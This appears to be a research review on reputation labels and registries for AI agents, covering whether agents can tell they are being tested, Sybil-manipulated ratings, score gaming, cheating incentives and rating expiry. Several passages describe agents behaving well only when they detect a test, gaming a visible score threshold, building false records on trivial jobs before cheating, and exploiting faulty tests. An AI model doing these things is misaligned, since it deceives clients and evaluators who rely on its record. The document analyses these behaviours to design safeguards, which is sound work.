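### What if the model guesses the purpose?

Language models are trained on descriptions of many of the experiments that researchers run on them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested whether naming Solomon Asch's conformity experiment in the prompt changes how models respond to it. In that experiment, the other participants unanimously give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt presented the task as routine, but conformed 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either case. The study did not test whether a model behaves the same way when it recognizes the experiment without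 being told.

Language models can often recognize what a simulation is testing. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulations of social behavior and asked six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to infer each simulation's purpose from its instructions. The models were right 65% of the time overall and 84% for strategic games and social dilemmas. In a pilot review of 39 papers, earlier models were right 51% of the time, although the difference may partly reflect the choice of papers.

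The auditors found that 91% of the simulations broke at least one of six principles, which cover matters such as memory, interaction between agents and hidden purposes. They also repeated five published experiments with stricter designs. One tested the theory that people prefer balanced relationships, in which a friend's enemy is also their enemy. The share of balanced groups fell from 61% to 34% under the full redesign, and hiding the experiment's purpose alone lowered it by 26 points. In another experiment, removing an instruction to show confirmation bias cut the share of agents who believed fake news from 56% to 33%. A prompt that tells an agent to live up to its reputation would create the same problem, because it instructs the agent to show the behavior being tested.

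These principles apply to claims about human society, and the auditors exclude studies that are only about how groups of machines behave. But whether a model guesses the purpose of an experiment also matters for reputation labels. A model that recognizes labeling theory might conform to its label in an experiment, as the theory predicts, and then ignore the label while booking someone's travel.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises a similar objection to an experiment in which pairs of models earned rewards for choosing the same word. The models gradually settled on shared words, but they may have recognized the game and reproduced its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers accept that training data can shape results but argue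 that it can't explain all the dynamics they observed.

One way to resolve such a dispute is to test a case where the textbook result and the proposed explanation predict different behavior. Chen's agents favored the other group after watching their own group do so, which a model reciting the usual theory of group loyalty would not have done. To test reputation labels, an experimenter could replace "defector" with an invented word defined by a rule, and replace the prisoner's dilemma with an unfamiliar task, such as two delivery agents deciding whether to share a loading bay. If conformity disappears, the original result may have depended on familiar words or a recognizable game.

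However, if the purpose is hidden, a model may assume that more has changed than the experimenter intended. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) varied grocery prices in prompts to GPT-4o mini. When the price was higher, the model also assumed that competing products cost more and that the customer had paid more last time. Its simulated purchases first rose and then fell as the price increased, whereas real people bought less as the price rose. The word "defector" could likewise lead a model to assume that its partners are hostile or that they defected first.

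Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model how the experiment works, including that the price is random. This reduced errors by between 1% and just over 60% for every model they tested. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behavior, which may account for some of the gain. An agent told that its label is random also has no reason to treat it as a description of itself.

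A reasonable compromise is to hide the hypothesis from the agents but tell them, in every condition, the payoffs, their partners' history and what each player can see. A useful extra test would be to tell some agents that their label was assigned by a coin toss. If they still conform, the word itself is influencing them rather than what it implies about their character.

Researchers can check whether a model guessed an experiment's purpose by reading its reasoning and by asking it directly. *Machine Spirits* (2026) did both in a simulated asset market. A keyword search of 1,800 explanations by OpenAI's o3 found the word "laboratory" 311 times. This suggests that o3 thought it was in an experiment, but it doesn't prove that o3 was reproducing known results, because the model mostly used the word while working out how to earn more.

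These questions should go to separate copies of the agent, because asking them can change its behavior. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) asked agents in a public goods game what others usually contribute and what people ought to contribute, then included the answers in the agents' later prompts. Average contributions rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points out of 10 in all four small models. Asking separate copies similar questions could show whether an agent labeled "defector" defects because it expects its partners to defect.

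### Testing the loop itself

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cooperation from 60% to 45%, an experimenter needs about 170 independent first choices in each condition. For a fall to 55%, the experimenter needs about 1,500. Later rounds of the same game don't count as independent choices, and testing many copies of one agent is no substitute for testing agents with different records.

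A single ten-round test can show that a label changes an agent's conduct, but not that the changed conduct leads to the agent getting the same label again. Testing for this second effect would require the registry to update labels over many periods, showing them to some agents and hiding them from others. If the model above is right, then at a threshold of six, "defector" labels would last more than twice as long when agents could see them.

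The experimenter could then remove the label but leave the record. If cooperation stays low, the agent may be imitating the defections that the label caused. Clearing the record too would test this. The experimenter could also give some agents several bad labels in a row, regardless of their conduct, to see whether each label lowers cooperation further, as it would have to in a spiral.

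## What should agent registries record, and who should see it?

Registries already publish ratings of AI agents, although nobody has run the experiments just described. Registry designers have to decide what to record, who can read it and how long it should count, with little direct evidence about how labels affect the agents they describe.

### ERC-8004 and the Agent Name Service

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries to help agents from different organizations decide whom to trust. The registries run on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared databases whose past entries nobody can delete. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry stores ratings. The validation registry would store independent checks of an agent's work, such as someone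 repeating a task and comparing the results.

The identity and reputation registries have operated since January 2026 and now exist on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. Developers have withdrawn the validation registry for further work.

Each rating contains a number, the rater's address and up to two tags that identify what the number measures. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* gives the example of a coding agent that scores 90 for quality and 40 for cost. The rater can also link to a longer report or to proof of payment. The registry does not combine ratings into an official score because critics of the early proposal argued that a single number would invite gaming. Separate services compute their own scores instead, and they may disagree about whether an agent is reliable.

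In the original proposal, an agent had to authorize a client before that client could rate it. The version now in use lets anyone with a blockchain address rate an agent, except its owner and operators. Agents can no longer block critics from rating them, but someone who controls many addresses can post as many ratings as they like.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft of the specification, includes functions that return an agent's ratings to anyone who asks. It doesn't place those ratings in the agent's own context. An operator could do that, and Implexa's *ERC-8004 Reputation Skill*, an add-on for agents, handles requests such as "What's my agent's reputation?" A partner could also mention a rating during a negotiation. Otherwise, an agent can work for months without seeing its ratings.

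The Agent Name Service is instead meant to verify an agent's identity. Its *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes an open draft specification that ties an agent's name, which includes a version number, to an internet domain. Other agents can check that the registration is current and that the agent holds the right cryptographic key. Sine (2026), an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard, writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that businesses will be able to check who operates an agent and whether its owner or software has changed.

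| Registry | What it stores | Who can read it | Would an agent normally see its own rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 identity | Number, owner, link to a description | Anyone | It has no ratings |
| ERC-8004 reputation | Ratings, tags, raters' addresses, links to evidence | Anyone | Only if someone looks it up for the agent or the agent does so itself |
| ERC-8004 validation (withdrawn) | Requests for checks, and results from 0 to 100 | Anyone | Probably, since the agent or its operator requests each check |
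| Agent Name Service | Domain, version, registration status, means of checking keys | Anyone dealing with the agent | It has no ratings |

For now, a public rating is more likely to affect an agent through its partners or operator than through its view of itself.

### What are the current ratings worth?

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They also looked for Sybil behavior, in which one party uses many accounts to pose as independent raters.

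| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a way to reach them | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Raters who showed signs of Sybil behavior | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings left once those raters are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The median cost of building or destroying a reputation with false ratings ranged from a quarter of a cent on Base to 5.5 cents on Ethereum. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that more than 98% of ratings on these networks had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top rating was enough to lift the typical rated agent's score above 90.

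The registries have since grown, but ratings are still sparse. On December 3, 2026, ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a commercial data page, listed 2.36 million registrations and 912,753 ratings. Ten addresses accounted for 34% of the ratings, and 92% of the 236,855 rated agents had only one rater. These figures cover more networks than Xiong and colleagues studied, so comparing the two sets of counts doesn't show how much the registries grew.

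The numbers may measure different things. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists tags for an 89% success rate and a response time of 560 milliseconds. Averaging the two gives a meaningless 324.5. A service that ignored the tags could give a slow agent an excellent reputation score.

A label based on such data may reflect the raters more than the agent. If the agent conformed to the label, the registry would make an arbitrary judgment come true. Requiring proof that the rater paid for a task would help, although two accounts with the same owner could still pay each other.

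### Can an agent have a reputation at all?

Even honest ratings may not work for language model agents. Hu and colleagues argue that reputation depends on eight conditions that human bodies largely guarantee and these agents lack.

| Condition | Why reputation needs it | Why an agent may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Old ratings must describe the same party | An operator can replace the model and keep the name |
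| Behavioral continuity | Past conduct must predict future conduct | Prompts, updates and long conversations change behavior |
| Repeated interaction | Future dealings must give a reason to behave well | A different agent may take its place between dealings |
| Memory | Both the agent and its community must remember | An operator can erase or edit the agent's memory |
| Observability | Others must see how it really behaves | It may behave well only when it detects a test |
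| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation must hurt | Its weights stay the same after a punishment |
| Costly identity | Offenders must not be able to start again cheaply | A new copy takes seconds to create |
| Social learning | Others must learn from an offender's punishment | Each agent reads only its own context |

Hu and colleagues compare giving an agent a reputation to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. Courts have never agreed on whether to hold each state or the whole person responsible. Hu and colleagues add that an agent doesn't even have the single body that the person's states share.

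An operator can exploit an agent's reputation by changing the model behind a trusted name, or escape a bad record by abandoning the name and registering another. Someone can also copy a trusted agent's behavior, modify the copy and benefit from its resemblance to the original. An agent can quickly build a misleadingly good record by completing thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours, then cheat on a valuable one.

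Hu and colleagues answer several objections. Companies have reputations without having bodies, but they reply that shareholders lose money and executives can go to prison. Product reviews work because products are physically stable and manufacturers are liable for defects. Better-trained models may be steadier, but an operator can still replace one. Models that keep learning would remember more, but their behavior would also keep changing. Human identity changes too, but nobody can copy a person or restore them to an earlier state. Hu and colleagues also answer the complaint that their analogy trivializes a disorder, saying that they are comparing problems of accountability, not experiences.

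The most important objection is that the operator can be held responsible. Hu and colleagues accept this for services with an identifiable operator. They argue that it fails when long chains of delegation leave someone with the blame but little control, and when an agent has no operator, for instance because another agent created it.

Their argument is strong for anonymous agents on open networks, but they overstate it when they call reputation "structurally inapplicable" to agents in general. Zhu and colleagues' agents helped one another far more when gossip could affect their future, although no model's weights changed. Reputation can influence an agent that expects a loss, even if the agent wouldn't suffer from it. Agents can also learn from another's punishment if they share a record. In Vaid's experiments, news of an audit and a penalty deterred some agents, but not most, from copying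 a cheat.

Hu and colleagues would rather constrain agents in advance, by monitoring their actions and stopping them automatically when they exceed their declared limits. They also propose tying an agent's identity to its exact configuration and resetting its reputation whenever the configuration changes. In doing so, they concede that a reputation can be informative while the configuration stays the same.

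### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) ask the narrower question of when a reputation is valuable enough to keep its holder honest if the holder can cheat once and then start again.

In their model, a better score and a longer record both attract more business. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each dollar of business. An agent that cheats takes a larger share *θ*, once, and then has to rebuild its reputation. A dollar in the next period is worth *β* dollars now. If reputation changes very slowly, an honest agent's fees on a dollar of business in every period are worth

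*f* + *βf* + *β*²*f* + … = *f*/(1 − *β*).

If we ignore any deposit, a better reputation therefore makes cheating more tempting when *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − *β*) and less tempting when *θ* is smaller.

The researchers' numerical examples use a fee of 6% and let a cheat take 70%. Suppose an agent handles $100 in each period and *β* is 0.9. Staying honest is worth $60 and cheating is worth $70, before counting the cost of starting again and the earnings afterwards. If a better reputation brings in ten times as much business, the advantage of cheating grows from $10 to $100. If *β* is 0.95, staying honest on $100 is worth $120, so the same increase in business makes honesty more attractive.

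A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can reverse the result. With *β* at 0.9, a deposit of $20 cuts the gain from cheating to $50, less than the $60 from honesty. But if locking up the deposit costs the agent $1 per period, the gain from honesty also falls to $50 and the advantage disappears.

The figures are illustrations, not measurements of real agents, but they show a risk that labeling theory does not account for. An agent labeled "reliable" could become less reliable because the label gives it more to steal. The calculation also applies to a human owner deciding when to sell a trusted agent or change its instructions. Singh notes that ERC-8004 identities can be sold, and that the reputation goes with them.

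### Which design choices have evidence behind them?

Nobody appears to have tested the main choices on agents that carry a registry's labels. Related experiments support some of these choices, but the others rest only on argument.

| Design choice | Strongest support so far |
|---|---|
| Require proof of the transaction | Measurements of real ratings |
| Tell agents that others will rate them | Experiments on publicity and gossip |
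| Show ratings to the operator but not the agent | Indirect evidence from experiments on instructions and identities |
| Record specific facts instead of character words | An experiment on detailed corrections, plus argument |
| Let ratings expire when the model changes | Argument |
| Offer a route to recovery | Argument, plus evidence from people |

### Should an agent see its own label?

A reputation can't work as an incentive on an agent that doesn't know it has one, but an agent can know that others will rate it without knowing its current rating. Jung and colleagues' models cooperated more when their choices were public, without seeing any label of their own. An operator could likewise tell an agent that clients will rate each job and that later clients will read the ratings, without showing it a label such as "defector".

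Hiding the label can make it harder for an agent to repair its reputation. An agent that can't see it has lost clients' trust may not try to regain it by offering a refund or accepting a smaller job first. It also can't point out that a rating belongs to a different agent. Models are poor at predicting their own behavior, so they may not notice such problems unless someone tells them.

The operator can do much of this instead. ERC-8004 lets anyone attach a response to a rating, so the operator could show, for example, that the client received a refund. The operator can also change the agent's instructions. Changing instructions reduced cheating by Erlei and Meub's sellers far more than making the sellers recognizable did. This is a good reason to make sure ratings reach the operator, but sending them there doesn't help when there is no operator or when the operator profits from the cheating.

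The main argument for hiding a bad label from an agent is that the agent might conform to it. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from experiments with assigned names and personas. Stronger models also sometimes reject an identity that doesn't fit. A more certain problem is that agents can game a label they can see. If six cooperative acts out of ten earn the label "reliable", an agent that can follow its own score may cooperate six times and then defect four times without losing the label. Hiding the exact score and the cut-off would make this harder, but clients need to know how a score works to trust it.

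It is also hard to hide a label from the agent it describes, because an agent that can search the web can look up its own entry in a public registry. In practice, hiding a label means keeping it out of the agent's instructions and routine messages. A registry could instead hide labels from the agent's partners. Hiding model families helped groups in the voting games, but those labels carried no information about conduct. Hiding an accurate warning about a cheat would remove the protection a registry is supposed to provide.

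### Facts instead of character words

A registry could replace "reliable" with "delivered 47 of 50 orders on time". The delivery record is more specific, and someone can check it against the orders, whereas "reliable" might refer to speed, honesty or the quality of the work. The record also gives the agent less reason to adopt a general character.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes a detailed version of this. In one example, an agent that summarizes contract clauses would publish a reliability of about 0.91, the test behind that figure, the length of text beyond which its accuracy falls, its software version and an expiry date. A client could also test the agent on a task with a known answer before giving it real work. Mittal argues that without such checks, clients can't tell an honest agent from one that exaggerates, so they trust both equally and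 the honest agent gains nothing from the money it spends on being better.

Small differences in reliability matter when agents delegate to one another. Mittal points out that a chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, is right only about 61% of the time (0.85³). If a registry called all three "reliable", a client could not see this.

Some experimental evidence supports giving agents specific facts. In an experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, agents made fewer later errors when a note identified a mistake and gave the correct value. A rating such as "entered Tuesday's meal under Monday" could help similarly, while "careless" would give the agent nothing to correct. But the experiment didn't compare facts with character words, so it doesn't show that replacing such words with facts would help.

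Recording facts instead of labels has drawbacks too. Partners have to understand the facts, and Zhu and colleagues found that bare numbers supported less cooperation than written messages. Some models may also repeat their past defections after seeing a list of them, even without a label. A registry could report that an agent exploited a faulty test but show the code only to auditors, so that other agents don't learn how to cheat.

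### Should ratings expire when the model changes?

In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer pointed out that the registered identity does not include the underlying model. Mittal proposes that a change of model should cancel earlier evidence and require new tests. Hu and colleagues would reset the reputation after any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory.

Applied literally, the stricter rule would prevent many agents from ever having a reputation. For example, an agent that saves a note about each client's preferred date format changes its memory after almost every job. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change must be to count. A more practical rule might reset ratings when the model or core instructions change, but not when the agent saves an ordinary note. This could miss a harmful note, so the operator would still need to monitor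 what the agent stores.

Resets also discard useful information. If a new version gets 91% of its first 30 test tasks right, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, falling to about 4 points after 200 tasks. Until then, a client may know less about the new version than it knew about the old one.

An operator could also abuse the rule by switching to a slightly different model whenever its agent earns a bad label. To prevent this, a registry could keep a separate record for each version and display the records together. A client might then see that version 3.2 failed to deliver 12 of 50 orders, that version 3.3 has no record yet, and that both have the same operator. The Agent Name Service could supply the version number and the operator's name, but only a rating service could add the history.

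Companies that host models sometimes update them without notice, so an operator may not know that its agent has changed. Mittal's expiry dates partly address this, because evidence expires even if nobody reports a new version. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes Cairn, a platform where agents share ratings of the tools and services they use. Cairn gradually reduces the weight of older ratings and gives less weight to scores based on little evidence.

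### Routes to recovery

The same method gives an agent a way to recover. A simple version estimates the chance of good conduct as

(*g* + 1)/(*g* + *b* + 2),

where *g* and *b* are the total weights of its good and bad ratings. An agent with ten new bad ratings and no good ones scores 1/12, or 8%. Suppose ratings lose half their weight every 30 days. After 60 days, the ten bad ratings count as 2.5. If the agent then earns ten good ratings, its score rises to 76%, compared with 50% if old ratings never lost weight.

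But under this formula, an agent with no ratings scores 50%. The owner of the agent with ten bad ratings would do better to register a new identity than to spend two months repairing the old one. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that when new identities are free, a market must either treat all newcomers with suspicion or let offenders return without penalty. A registry can give owners a reason to repair a bad record only if it makes starting again worse, for example by limiting new agents to small jobs or requiring a deposit.

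Evidence about people suggests that removing a bad label can help. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2020) studied people in Michigan whose convictions a court had removed from the public record. They generally had to wait at least five years and then apply to a judge. Within a year of expungement, their wages were more than 22% higher than their earlier wage trend predicted, mostly because people with little or no work found more of it. Few people with expunged records committed further crimes, and their crime rates compared favorably with those of the general population.

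These people had already stayed out of trouble for years, a judge had approved their applications, and some may have applied because they were about to look for work. Their low crime rates therefore don't prove that expungement prevented crime. The rise in wages is better evidence of an effect, because Prescott and Starr compared each person's wages with their earlier trend, although some of the rise may reflect when people chose to apply. Expungement changed what employers could see, so the result fits a peer effect better than a change in how people saw themselves.

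Only 6.5% of people eligible for expungement received it within five years of qualifying. A registry that requires operators to appeal their agents' ratings might have the same problem, especially if an operator has hundreds of agents. Ratings that automatically count for less over time would avoid it.

ERC-8004 ratings can't be fully expunged, because nobody can delete them from a blockchain. The person who posted a rating can revoke it, and scoring services can then leave it out. But Quicknode's scoring service lowers an agent's reliability score if many of its ratings have been revoked. This may catch agents that pressure clients to take back complaints, but it could also penalize an agent whose clients corrected honest mistakes.

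*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) proposes a way for agents to prove claims about their reputation without revealing the underlying data. An agent could show that its recent record meets a client's standard while keeping older incidents private. But an agent with a serious past offense could also choose the most flattering true claim, so clients would need to decide which facts every agent must disclose.

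*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to combine an agent's reputations from several blockchains, takes the opposite approach. Its penalties stay with an identity permanently, even after the agent cuts its link to the network where it earned them, so an agent can't escape a penalty by moving between networks. Gatta and colleagues' model gives some support to severe penalties, since cheating is less attractive when the agent loses more reputation for it. But, as with the unforgiving strategy that Zhu and colleagues analyzed, an agent that can never regain clients' trust has no reason to improve.

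Permanent penalties also affect owners unequally, because an anonymous owner can abandon a penalized identity, while a company with a known name and a long history has to keep its record. For such companies' agents, a registry could follow Michigan's treatment of expunged convictions, which are hidden from the public but available to the police. Auditors would keep access to the full history, and clients would see verified results from recent jobs.
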